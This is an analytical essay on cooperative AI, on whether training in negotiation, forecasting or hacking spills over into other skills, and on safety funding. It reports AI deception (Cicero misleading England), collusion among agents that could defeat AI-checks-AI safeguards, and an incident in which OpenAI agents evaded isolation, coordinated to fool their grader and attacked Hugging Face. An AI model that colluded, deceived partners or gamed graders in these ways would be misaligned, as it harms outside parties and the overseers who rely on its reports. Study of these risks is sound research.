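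Cooperation can also harm outsiders, even when the participants treat each other well. Companies that fix prices and students who share exam answers are cooperating successfully. Dafoe and colleagues cite research suggesting that pricing algorithms may learn to keep prices high together without exchanging messages.

They nevertheless suggested that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to be good overall. Cooperation benefits the participants by definition, while improvements in coercion partly cancel out, just as two chess players who both take lessons stay evenly matched. They added that nuclear weapons have not led to more destruction, because the leaders who hold them are more careful with each other. They also argued that large cooperative groups, from multicellular organisms to modern states, have historically tended to do better than small parasitic ones.

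The argument depends heavily on the gains being widely shared. If a company's agent negotiates with a customer who has a much weaker agent or none, nothing offsets its improved skill at coercion. The nuclear example is also less reassuring than it sounds, because misunderstandings brought the nuclear powers close to catastrophe, which is part of the case for AI forecasting. Dafoe and colleagues presented their view as a hypothesis and asked which abilities help cooperation more than coercion.

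*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides failures among AI agents into miscoordination (agents with the same goal fail to coordinate), conflict (agents with different goals clash) and collusion (agents cooperate where people want them to compete). Better cooperative skills should reduce the first two but may increase collusion. Collusion would undermine some proposed AI safeguards, which rely on one AI system to check another. By design, the report omits most benefits of multi-agent systems, so it doesn't show whether cooperative skills do more good than harm.

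### One device for promises and threats

A simple game with invented payoffs shows how commitments can serve both cooperation and coercion. Two agents, A and B, each decide whether to invest in a shared project. In the last two rows, neither has invested and A demands money from B.

| What happens | A gets | B gets | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither invests | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Only A invests | 0 | 8 | 8 |
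| Both invest | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| A threatens B, and B pays | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A threatens B, B refuses, and A carries out the threat | 2 | −1 | 1 |

A earns more by not investing, whatever B does: 8 instead of 6 if B invests, and 3 instead of 0 if B doesn't. The same holds for B. Both therefore keep their money and get 3, although each would get 6 if both invested. This is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Dafoe and colleagues note that better understanding and communication cannot solve it, because the players already know everything relevant. A binding, unconditional promise by A to invest also fails, because B then does best by not investing, which gives B 8 and A nothing.

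A conditional commitment solves the problem. Once A credibly commits to invest if and only if B does, B gets 6 by investing and 3 by not investing. B therefore invests, and the total payoff rises from 6 to 12.

Now suppose A and B start from the position where both have 3, and A can do 4 units of damage to B at a cost of 1 to itself. A uses the same device to commit itself to doing this unless B pays 3. B can pay and end with 0, or refuse and end with 3 − 4 = −1, so it pays. If B refuses anyway, A ends with 3 − 1 = 2 and the total falls to 1.

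A needs the device in both cases because it would otherwise want to change its mind. Once B has invested, A could gain 2 by keeping its own money. Once B has refused to pay, A would save 1 by dropping the threat. If the device fines A for breaking its word, the fine must exceed 2 to secure the promise but only 1 to secure the threat. With these payoffs, a device too weak to support cooperation can still support extortion, though other payoffs could reverse that.

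A successful threat doesn't change the total, which is 6 before and after B pays. Researchers who scored agents by their joint earnings would therefore see no harm from extortion as long as the victims gave in. A doesn't need to be sure of success either. If B pays with probability p, A expects

6p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 4p

which is more than the 3 it already has whenever p is above 1/4.

B can also use a commitment to defend itself. If A knows that B has committed never to pay, a threat would only cost A money. But if both commit before learning what the other has done, A must carry out its threat and the total falls to 1. Hammond and colleagues list mistaken or overly rigid commitments as a risk alongside extortion, and they propose research on limiting agents' power to commit.

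Dafoe and colleagues tentatively suggest favoring commitments that need everyone's consent, such as contracts. In the example, both agents would sign a contract to invest, because each gains 3, but B would not sign one that only took 3 from it. Consent protects B less if A can threaten it into signing. It doesn't protect outsiders, such as the customers of two sellers who could sign a contract to raise their prices.

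### Cicero and the meaning of honesty

Meta announced Cicero, probably the best-known AI negotiator, in November 2022. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private, without binding agreements, and then move at the same time. One part of the system predicted the other players' moves and chose Cicero's own, and a language model wrote messages to fit the plan. In 40 anonymous online games against people, Cicero scored more than twice the human average.

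Meta's researchers described Cicero as largely honest and helpful to the players it messaged, because they had designed its messages to reflect the moves it planned at the time. In a 2024 survey of AI deception, Peter Park, Hendrycks and three colleagues disputed this with examples from the games. Playing France, Cicero agreed with Germany on a move into the North Sea that would threaten England. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone entered the North Sea. Meta replied that it had trained the models only to play Diplomacy.

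The two sides disagreed partly about what honesty requires. If a message only has to match the current plan, Cicero could offer an alliance, calculate a turn later that betrayal was the better move, and still count as honest. An ally would have needed a binding commitment, which the rules of Diplomacy do not provide. But this defense does not apply to the North Sea example, where Cicero had made its plan with Germany before it reassured England.

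Betrayal is a normal part of Diplomacy, so Cicero is weak evidence about negotiators built for other purposes. Today's general models are also far more capable outside the game than Cicero was. But Cicero does show that a developer can try to make a system honest and still produce one that misleads people when its objective is to win.

### Differential progress on cooperative intelligence

At the Cooperative AI Foundation's March 2022 seminar *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI*, Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin argued that the foundation should choose research projects that improve skills that reliably raise social welfare, and avoid improving skills that are "dangerously dual-use". They called this differential progress on cooperative intelligence, an application of differential technology development to cooperation. They also presented early work on how to define and measure it.

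The Cooperative AI Foundation is a charity that grew out of the 2020 paper, according to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a summary by GovAI, the research center where Dafoe worked. The foundation adopted the proposal as a policy. It defines cooperative capabilities as those that increase social welfare "in a wide range of environments", and it wants research to advance them relative to skills that are also useful for deceiving, manipulating or disempowering others.

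Under this definition, how a skill is judged depends on which environments researchers test. The ability to make binding commitments adds 6 to the total in the investment game and subtracts 5 when an extortion attempt fails. A test with many joint projects and few opportunities for extortion would therefore make it look safe. Researchers would also need to check whether anyone ends up worse off than before, because the total does not reflect successful extortion.

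The Cooperative AI Foundation treats the question as unsettled. In one call for proposals, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, it asks to what extent differential development of beneficial cooperative capabilities is possible. It also distinguishes capabilities from propensities. An agent may be very good at extortion but never attempt it, or eager to help but too incompetent to be useful.

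Hendrycks and his co-author had propensity in mind when they advised researchers in 2022 to give agents "intrinsic dispositions to cooperate", so that they would help strangers, return help and take an interest in whether others achieve their goals. They warned that a more naive approach would only make agents better at playing games, including cooperative ones, and so advance general capabilities. They considered cooperation the part of systemic safety most directly aimed at existential risk from AI, but gave it their lowest rating for tractability, partly because research on several agents making sequences of decisions was then very difficult.

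They also warned about collusion and gave the same advice. A disposition to help strangers encourages cooperation but doesn't help a small group act against everyone else. Cooperation, as they define it, is also open to newcomers and benefits from transparency, while collusion is limited to a fixed group and often depends on secrecy. They therefore expected work on honesty to discourage collusion.

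This reasoning is sensible, but colluding agents may be strangers too. An agent that helps whoever contacts it will also help a stranger with a harmful plan. The disposition has to include concern for people outside the conversation whom a plan affects.

### Do more capable models cooperate more?

If models became more cooperative as they became more capable, research on cooperative dispositions would be less needed. In 2022, Hendrycks and his co-author thought agents that plan far ahead might have more reason to cooperate, but noted that powerful people often prefer to dominate. Tests of language models have since given mixed results.

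The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments with older models. In repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 cooperated more than people do, while the newer Llama 3 exploited opponents unless those opponents always cooperated. GPT-4 permanently stopped cooperating after a single betrayal. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) tested public goods games, in which players choose how much to contribute to a shared fund, and found that models trained to reason at length cooperated less.

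Cooperation can also fall when a model has more information. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 99% of its Prisoner's Dilemma choices when shown one past round, but in 25% when shown 80. A short test would have missed this drop. Three other models cooperated almost every time, however many past rounds they were shown, so a longer memory doesn't generally make models uncooperative.

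In the broadest comparison, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models played 38 standard games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in single-round Prisoner's Dilemmas. The models were much more alike in skill, scoring from 0.62 to 0.85 on coordination and from 0.54 to 0.90 on strategic depth.

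Affonso describes the range in cooperation as a 48-fold difference, a ratio that is so large mainly because the lowest rate is close to zero. The gap of 70 percentage points is still considerable.

He also concludes that the developer predicts cooperation better than a model's size, generation or reasoning ability does. His figures leave a lot of variation within each company:

| Developer | Lowest rate of cooperation | Highest rate of cooperation |
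| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 39.3% | 71.5% |
| Google | 8.3% | 56.8% |
| OpenAI | 1.5% | 53.7% |

Cooperation rose from one generation of Google models to the next, but among OpenAI's small models it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. The larger GPT-5.4, also one of OpenAI's newer models, cooperated 48.4% of the time. Greater capability apparently has no consistent effect on cooperation.

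The average cooperation rate can also hide why a model cooperates. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its choices through the ninth round and never in the tenth, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10% to 20% for people. Gemini 3 Pro therefore seems to cooperate to protect its reputation. Opus 4.6 may be more disposed to cooperate, although Affonso acknowledges that the model may just not apply the usual reasoning about final rounds. A high average is weak evidence that a model will behave well when it can't be punished for doing otherwise.

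In these games, a player can gain by refusing to cooperate. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, removed that incentive. Ten agents running the same model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that required information held by other agents. Sending information was free, and the sender kept a copy. Every agent's instructions were to cooperate and maximize the group's total revenue. A simple program that requested everything it needed and answered every request completed 204 tasks.

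Eight models fell short of this by very different amounts. OpenAI's o3 achieved only 17% of the program's output, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. Eight models are too few to establish whether capability predicts cooperation. Yadav and colleagues report that it does not, because output had a correlation of only 0.16 with Chatbot Arena ratings, but a standard approximation puts the 95% interval at roughly −0.6 to 0.8, which is compatible with a strong relation in either direction. Output is also an imperfect measure of cooperation because it depends on competence as well as willingness.

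To separate the two, the team automated half of the exchange at a time. When the system sent all requests automatically, an agent's main remaining job was to answer them, so a low score suggested unwillingness. When the system answered all requests, a low score suggested incompetence. The following table gives results for five of the models as a percentage of the program's output:

| Model | Normal play | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
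| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |

The results suggest that Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information readily but did its own tasks badly, while o3 could do the tasks but didn't share information. The private reasoning that weak performers wrote before acting supports this interpretation for some models, because it included decisions to withhold information.

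The result for o3-mini is harder to explain. It answered 94.6% of requests in normal play, so it appeared willing to share, but its output fell by about two thirds when the requests became automatic. The larger number of requests may have overwhelmed it. If so, the automatic-request test measures more than willingness to share.

Both studies tested models much weaker than those released since, so the individual scores are mainly of historical interest. Together, the studies still give little reason to expect cooperation to improve by itself as models become more capable.

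### When agents help each other against outsiders

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 cooperated on a large scale at the expense of others. They were taking a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

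Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. They worked together to find a way to fool the program they expected to grade them, and the attack began as part of this effort.

The agents' organization drew on all four abilities that Dafoe and colleagues had named. They asked each other for help and shared what they found. Some offered to protect another agent's work in return for the same protection. They developed conventions for stopping or vetoing actions, and they added a way to sign messages after cases of impersonation. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would gain information for the group, and agents acting as recruiters pressed others to do the same.

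An agent that gives up its own success to help others would score very well on most tests of cooperation. According to METR, the agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment. They joined partly because they expected the research to be useful to many of them, and partly from a "general inclination to help their 'peers'". This inclination did not extend to Hugging Face, which the attack harmed.

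The incident also weakens the hope that groups of cooperative AI systems will restrain harmful ones. METR looked at 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, and more than 90% of them joined in. A LessWrong discussion, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, includes a passage from the report about an agent that considered the activity malicious and refused to take part, but one refusal is little evidence that agents would work together to stop an attack.

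But these agents were poorly suited to restraining each other. They were copies of a few related models and had similar tasks, so an argument that persuaded one was likely to persuade many. METR suggests that this similarity also helped them understand very short messages. Models from different developers, with different tasks, might restrain each other better, but it would probably also be harder for them to cooperate for good purposes.

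METR had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI to analyze the records, so its account of the agents' reasoning is less certain than its count of messages. It did not investigate how training had produced the behavior, so the incident provides no evidence that research on cooperative AI contributed to it. The incident does show that researchers should test for this behavior before they try to make agents more helpful to each other.

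### Can the disposition change without the skill?

In Affonso's games, models with similar scores for coordination and strategic depth had very different rates of cooperation. Models that cooperated more also didn't consistently demand less when bargaining with other models. These results are encouraging because they suggest that a disposition to cooperate doesn't require unusual strategic skill or make a model a weak negotiator. But Affonso compared finished models that differed in many ways, so the comparison can't show whether a particular change in training would raise cooperation without changing strategic skill.

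Yadav and colleagues changed the setting instead of the model, which avoids the general spillover that training might cause. They paid agents a small bonus for sharing information truthfully, which greatly improved results for models that had withheld it. Clear instructions about when to request, send and submit roughly doubled the output of models whose main problem was competence. However, the bonus doesn't necessarily make a model more cooperative in other settings, and someone has to know in advance which behavior to reward.

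Some changes to the setting improve skill instead. The *Agentic Large Language Models* survey describes a prompt that tells a model to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. This significantly improved coordination and made people more likely to believe they were playing with a person. An agent could use the same prediction to exploit the other player.

An agent disposed to cooperate still needs some skill at judging whom to trust, because one that always cooperates is easy to exploit. In the investment game, for example, such an agent gets nothing from a partner who never invests.

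A simple calculation shows how good its judgment must be. Suppose that a fraction s of all agents are cooperators, who always recognize each other and invest together. The rest never invest, but they fool a cooperator into investing with probability e. If agents meet at random, the average payoffs are

cooperator: 6s + 3(1 − s)(1 − e)

exploiter: 3 + 5se

Cooperators do at least as well as exploiters when

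e ≤ 3s / (3 + 2s)

Cooperators can be wrong about exploiters up to 37.5% of the time if they make up half of all agents, but only up to about 9% of the time if they make up a tenth. They therefore need much better judgment while they are rare. Being able to tell who is trusting would also help a swindler.

But researchers don't have to train stronger models to improve this judgment. They could use the understanding that models already have, or provide reliable records of how agents have behaved. Such records help an agent choose partners without making it a better strategist. However, colluding agents can also benefit from knowing whom they are dealing with, as the signed messages in the Hugging Face incident show.

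However, the agent's owner may not want it to be cooperative. If the other agent has already invested, an agent that invests too earns its owner 6, while one that keeps its money earns 8. Hammond and colleagues warn that competition can select for undesirable dispositions in this way. A binding contract removes the conflict because neither side can then keep its money while the other invests. The owner gets 6 from a joint investment and 3 from no deal, so it is better to send an agent that is willing to sign.

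## Does training on hacking, forecasting or negotiation improve a model at other tasks?

Contracts and track records can make agents more cooperative without changing the models that run them. Other research in all three areas involves training the model itself, which might also improve abilities the training didn't target. Correlations across models can't show whether it does, but a few researchers have trained models on games or forecasting questions and then tested them on other tasks. For hacking exercises, the published results mostly concern how training on other tasks affects hacking ability.

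### A test with copies of one model

The cleanest test starts with three copies of the same model. Researchers train one copy on, say, forecasting questions. They train another on unrelated material, using the same method and the same amount of computing, and leave the last one alone. All three copies then take tests that have nothing to do with forecasting. If T, K and B are the scores of the trained, control and untrained copies, then

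T − B = (T − K) + (K − B)

Most papers report T − B, which includes K − B, the gain that any training of this kind would produce, for example because the model learned to put its answer where the grading program checks for it. Only T − K comes from forecasting in particular. A developer that would otherwise leave the model as it is should look at T − B, and one that would otherwise train it on something else should look at T − K.

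The effects may be small, so a test needs many questions to detect them. If both copies of the model answer about half of N questions correctly, and their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(0.5/N). That is 5 percentage points for 200 questions and half a point for 20,000. Giving both copies the same questions usually reduces this error. Researchers should also repeat the training with different random seeds, since runs that differ only in their seed rarely end at exactly the same score.

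### What can spread when the weights stay fixed

A scaffold doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), so T − B is zero by construction for work that only applies an existing model.

Such work can still help other people build stronger systems. A search tool made for forecasters will also find documents for chemists. Developers can train another model on records of a scaffolded model's successes, which changes the second model's weights.

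Training environments built for one task can also be reused for others. The 2026 post *we should be scaling rl on forecasting* describes an imitation of the internet that stops at a chosen date, built from old Wikipedia revisions, a news archive and saved web pages. A model can practice researching a past question there without coming across the answer. This environment was built for forecasting, but a developer could use much the same one to train a general research agent.

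Published training methods transfer most easily to other tasks. The post recommends a small correction to a common training algorithm, which otherwise distorts the reward for stating honest probabilities. That correction is useful wherever a model has to report its confidence.

### Games that improved mathematics

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study to the ideal test. It trained small language models on tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker called Kuhn poker, and Simple Negotiation, in which two players trade goods that they value differently. The training included no mathematics problems. The study then gave the models eight tests, six in mathematics and two in science and general knowledge.

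The training used self-play, in which one model plays both sides, so its opponent improves as fast as it does. The winner of a game gets 1, the loser −1, and a draw counts as 0. The algorithm then makes the winner's reasoning and moves more likely in future. Since one seat may have an advantage, such as moving first, the algorithm subtracts the average result for that seat:

advantage = result − average result for this role in this game

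Without this correction, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning, and their mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

The team ran the most comparisons on a model called Qwen3-4B-Base, which had not yet had training to follow instructions:

| Further training | Average score on the eight tests | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34.0 | |
| Self-play, negotiation | 40.0 | +6.0 |
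| Self-play, tic-tac-toe | 41.3 | +7.3 |
| Self-play, poker | 43.4 | +9.4 |
| Self-play, tic-tac-toe and poker | 41.3 | +7.3 |
| Self-play, all three games | 44.5 | +10.5 |
| Imitating 25,000 winning games by a larger model | 39.7 | +5.7 |
| Poker against a fixed opponent (a Gemini model) | 33.4 | −0.6 |
| Mathematics problems | 46.0 | +12.0 |

Training on negotiation was followed by a 6-point gain in unrelated subjects, but training on tic-tac-toe, which involves no negotiation, produced a larger gain. With tic-tac-toe as the control, T − K is 40.0 − 41.3 = −1.3 points. In the same table, adding negotiation to the other two games raised the score from 41.3 to 44.5, or by 3.2 points. These estimates have opposite signs, and neither is reliable. Adding tic-tac-toe to poker lowered the score by 2.1 points, so either the games interfere with each other or single runs vary a good deal.

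Most of the gain therefore probably comes from something the games have in common. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, the untrained model scored 47.2 and the three single-game models scored 57.7, 57.7 and 57.0. The untrained model won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against another Gemini model, while a program choosing moves at random won 24.5%. Its self-play games lasted 1.7 moves on average, too few to finish a game of tic-tac-toe, so it presumably often failed to make a legal move. The training may have partly taught the model to think a problem through and then give a valid answer, which helps on nearly any test.

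Training on poker against a fixed opponent lowered the score instead, slightly with one opponent and to 29.6 with another. The choice of training method changed the result for poker by up to 13.8 points, compared with at most 3.4 for the choice of game.

Liu and colleagues have a more specific explanation, that habits of reasoning carry over from games to mathematics. They had GPT-4.1 classify the model's reasoning in poker games and mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model split problems into cases in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions, which they call near-perfect transfer. Similar frequencies don't establish transfer, because a model may split mathematics problems into cases without ever having played poker. Comparing these solutions with those of a control copy trained on something else would be more convincing.

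Models that had already had further training gained much less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 points, and a model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.4. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the paper reports an improvement of 2%, but the eight scores it lists work out to a gain of only 1.0 point. The leading commercial models have had far more training in reasoning than any of these, so they might gain even less from such simple games, though they might still learn something from harder ones.

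The study also found weak evidence of dual-use spillover from negotiation training to deception. In a game called Truth and Deception, one player knows which of several statements is true and tries to mislead the other, who asks questions. The model trained on negotiation won 55.8% of its games against the models trained on tic-tac-toe and poker. Against a Gemini model, negotiation training raised the model's win rate from 49.6% to 82.8%, but poker training raised it to 81.6%, so nearly all of the gain was again a general improvement. The win rates also don't separate skill at lying from skill at detecting lies.

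The 2022 posts warned that training agents on positive-sum games, where both sides can gain, might improve planning in general. *SPIRAL* makes this more plausible, but it did not test such games. Although its players could both benefit from a trade, the reward depended only on who won, and the paper leaves cooperative games to future work. The paper also provides no evidence about training a disposition to cooperate, which Hendrycks and his co-author recommended instead. The Cooperative AI Foundation helped fund the study, so at least one funder with an interest in safety has supported work that raises general reasoning scores.

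### Forecasting training and the difference between accuracy and calibration

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had language models turn about 248,000 news articles into about 52,000 questions, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine by a certain date. They then trained Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, on these questions. The resulting model, OpenForecaster8B, had a better Brier score on new questions than GPT-OSS-120B, which is about fifteen times its size.

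The model gives one answer and a probability q that it is right. In the team's version of the Brier score, higher is better. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer really has a chance p of being right, the expected score is

p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q²

which is highest when q = p, so honesty pays. The expected score is then p². But this makes a good guess at a hard question almost worthless. A 10% guess earns 0.01 on average, while answering "Unknown" with zero confidence earns 0. A copy trained on this reward alone did give "Unknown" as its answer in about 40% of cases. The team then added 1 point for each correct answer, so that the same guess earns 0.11 on average, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

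The copy rewarded only for correct answers had the opposite drawback. It became more accurate but so overconfident that its Brier score was worse than if it had always reported zero confidence. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes this as a known problem with such rewards, because they give a confident wrong answer the same score as a cautious one. A paper that reports only accuracy or only calibration may therefore hide a loss in the other.

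Two questions from the study show the difference. When asked which agency replaces driving licenses in Northern Ireland, the model gave the same wrong answer before and after training, but its confidence fell from 70% to 20%. This raised its score from −0.49 to −0.04 without making its answer more accurate. When asked who would lead the Tour de France after stage eight, the model switched from a wrong answer at 10% confidence to the right one at 60%. Its accuracy improved, and its score rose from −0.01 to 0.84.

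Chandak and colleagues found that the calibration gains from forecasting training carried over to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and to GPQA and MMLU-Pro, none of which involve forecasting. They claim only better calibration on these tests. They chart accuracy on general benchmarks but give no figures for it in the text, so the study doesn't establish whether forecasting training also made the model more knowledgeable or better at reasoning elsewhere.

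Even the gain in calibration may have little to do with forecasting. The copy rewarded only for correct answers practiced on the same questions and became badly calibrated, so the difference came from the reward. An earlier method by Damani and colleagues used a similar reward on questions from other fields and also improved calibration. The gain on other tests may also just reflect a habit of stating lower probabilities everywhere. That would make an overconfident model better calibrated even if it were no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

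Hendrycks and his co-author counted accuracy as a general capability and calibration as a separate safety goal. By that standard, the spillover Chandak and colleagues demonstrated is welcome. It also has commercial value, because a well-calibrated model can decline to answer when its confidence is low. An earlier version of *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reported that the training reduced made-up answers on SimpleQA.

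Accuracy did not even carry over reliably from one kind of forecasting question to another. Training on 20,000 yes-or-no questions raised the Brier score on open-ended questions only from −0.009 to 0.004, while training on the same number of open-ended questions raised it to 0.086. Training on open-ended questions alone did not improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Similarly, *we should be scaling rl on forecasting* reports that a model trained to predict the prices of popular bets improved quickly on those but did poorly on other questions. It tentatively attributes this to the model learning to look for existing forecasts online instead of reasoning for itself.

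Training on poor data can make a model worse even at forecasting. *Curating the Future*, a 2026 version of the OpenForecaster paper, reports that performance dropped when the team trained on questions it had not carefully filtered. One reason is that many of the raw questions gave away the answer. All this makes a large accidental gain in an unrelated skill such as programming less likely, but doesn't rule it out.

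Other studies of this kind give little evidence about unrelated tasks. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model that forecast better than one with 235 billion, but both of its test sets consist of forecasting questions. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports gains in accuracy and calibration on 1,265 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that one such model, trained on tens of thousands of questions made from news, has not been tested even in expert tournaments or real-money betting.

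Spillover seems most likely when the model has to find its own information. The *scaling rl* post describes training DeepSeek V3.1, a much larger model, to search, read web pages and run code before making a forecast. According to the post, such training should produce a better understanding of how the world develops and better advice on everyday decisions. These would be general capabilities, and research is on the 2022 list of abilities that safety work should not advance. However, the post reports only forecasting scores, from 100 past Metaculus questions and live competitions. Comparing the model on other research tasks with a copy that had practiced searching for something else would test whether the training has these wider benefits.

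### Security exercises and ordinary coding

Researchers train hacking agents mainly on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent must break into a deliberately vulnerable program and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) trained models on worked examples of these exercises and reports an average gain of 11.4 percentage points across three sets of exercises. Solving an exercise usually means exploiting a flaw, so this is a direct gain in a skill attackers use. The 2022 advice to build detectors and not automated penetration testers would have excluded this kind of training.

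There seems to be no controlled test of whether training on hacking also improves ordinary programming, which is the important question for general spillover. *Cyber-Zero*'s main results cover only security exercises.

Researchers have also tested the opposite direction, whether training on other tasks improves hacking. SWE-agent-LM-32B, which its developers trained to fix ordinary software, did worse on every set of security exercises than a general model of the same size and family without that training. *Cyber-Zero* found that models in the SWE-agent-LM family often failed to follow instructions, and suggests that they had overfitted, meaning they had adapted too closely to one kind of task. But the 32B model could still follow basic instructions, so that failure alone doesn't explain its low scores. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) also says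 that general training on code does not transfer well to security.

These results probably don't conflict with Anthropic's statement that the hacking skill of Claude Mythos Preview came from general progress in code and reasoning. The model that specialized in fixing software was small, while a leading developer trains a far larger one on a huge variety of tasks. *Cyber-Zero* also found that the strength of the underlying model still strongly predicted success after security training.

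Neither finding shows what security training does to ordinary coding. Training on one task can improve a second task more than training on the second improves the first. Practice at hacking might well help a model find bugs of every kind, or it might narrow the model's abilities, as software training seems to have done with the SWE-agent-LM models. Researchers could find out by comparing a security-trained model with a control copy given the same amount of practice at fixing ordinary bugs. Until someone does, it would be wrong to call security training either harmless to the general balance of capabilities or general capability research.

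### Was the work mostly engineering?

In 2022 Hendrycks and his co-author defended both cyberdefense and forecasting research by arguing, in nearly the same words, that much of the work is engineering and "not influencing upstream models". This still describes the best-known projects fairly well. DARPA's finalists built scaffolds around existing models, and according to the *scaling rl* post, the best way to forecast is still to use heavy scaffolding and combine answers from several models. But a growing body of work in both areas now changes model weights.

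Even that work mostly doesn't change the general models that other people build on. OpenForecaster8B is a modified copy of Qwen3-8B, and the original remains the same. For a general spillover to be important, the training therefore has to improve unrelated abilities and the developer of a widely used model has to adopt it.

Adoption is the easier condition to meet. The data and code for OpenForecaster8B are public, and the training questions cost about $2,200 to make. The *scaling rl* post argues that large developers have not yet seriously trained their models to forecast, because a few thousand dollars of such training achieved more than two years of general progress. The post predicts that they will start. If they do, the 2022 claim will no longer hold for forecasting, and it will matter whether the training improves anything else.

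Finding out would take little computing time, at least for small models. Each *SPIRAL* run on the 4-billion-parameter model took eight GPUs about 25 hours, or 200 GPU-hours. The final OpenForecaster run took about 1,000 GPU-hours, and a control copy would have needed about as many more. Chandak and colleagues estimate that the whole project used about 20,000 GPU-hours.

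## How much does safety-funded work add to what companies already build?

Even if a comparison with a control copy showed that forecasting or security training improves a model at unrelated tasks, the gain might matter little, because companies already spend tens of billions of dollars a year on making models more capable. Many people who work on AI safety dismiss capability externalities for this reason. Their argument holds for a typical small program but is weaker when the whole field adopts a program's method. The same reasoning also raises a problem for funders, because companies may be about to build the protection that funders want to pay for.

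### The argument from scale

In a 2026 forum discussion of the Anthropic Fellows program, in which junior researchers do safety projects under a mentor, a critic objected that some projects were not about safety. One commenter did not mind if a sixth of the projects turned out not to be about safety and another sixth helped both safety and capabilities. Research often leads to results that researchers did not plan, and a few successful projects provide most of the value. The commenter estimated that investment in AI capabilities was about 30 times investment in safety, and considered capability externalities less important than safetywashing, companies' support for safety policies and the difficulty of alignment. The commenter would have felt differently during a ten-year pause on capabilities research. That exception makes sense because the side effects of safety work could then make up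 much of the remaining progress.

Soon after the launch of ChatGPT, a researcher who had done early work on training from human feedback estimated that if a tenth of all AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about externalities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. By the same researcher's estimate, even 10% more people working directly on capabilities would speed it up by only about 3%, because of crowding and the importance of computing power. The researcher called this a rough argument, but complained that the safety community had produced no reasonable calculation to support its emphasis on externalities.

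### What each side spends

The 30 to 1 ratio also came without a calculation, but newer figures make one possible. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people who seek or give grants, lists eleven funders whose giving adds up to about $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. Many entries are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives to another. At least one entry seems slightly too high for AI safety alone. The bulletin lists $35 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, but *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts the fund's total for all causes at about $34 million, of which about 86% went to AI.

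The figures for OpenAI come from audited accounts that Zitron (2026) made public in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. He says the Financial Times verified them. Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, reports that OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026, roughly triple the year before, though this includes serving customers. For Anthropic, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates the cost of computing for everything except serving customers.

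| Spending | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI safety grants, eleven funders | about $0.55 billion | about $1.8 billion expected |
| OpenAI, research and development | $19.2 billion | no figure yet |
| OpenAI, computing for all purposes | about $17 billion | about $50 billion committed |
| Anthropic, computing for training, research and internal use | at least $1.2 billion in the first half | at least $5.9 billion in the first half |

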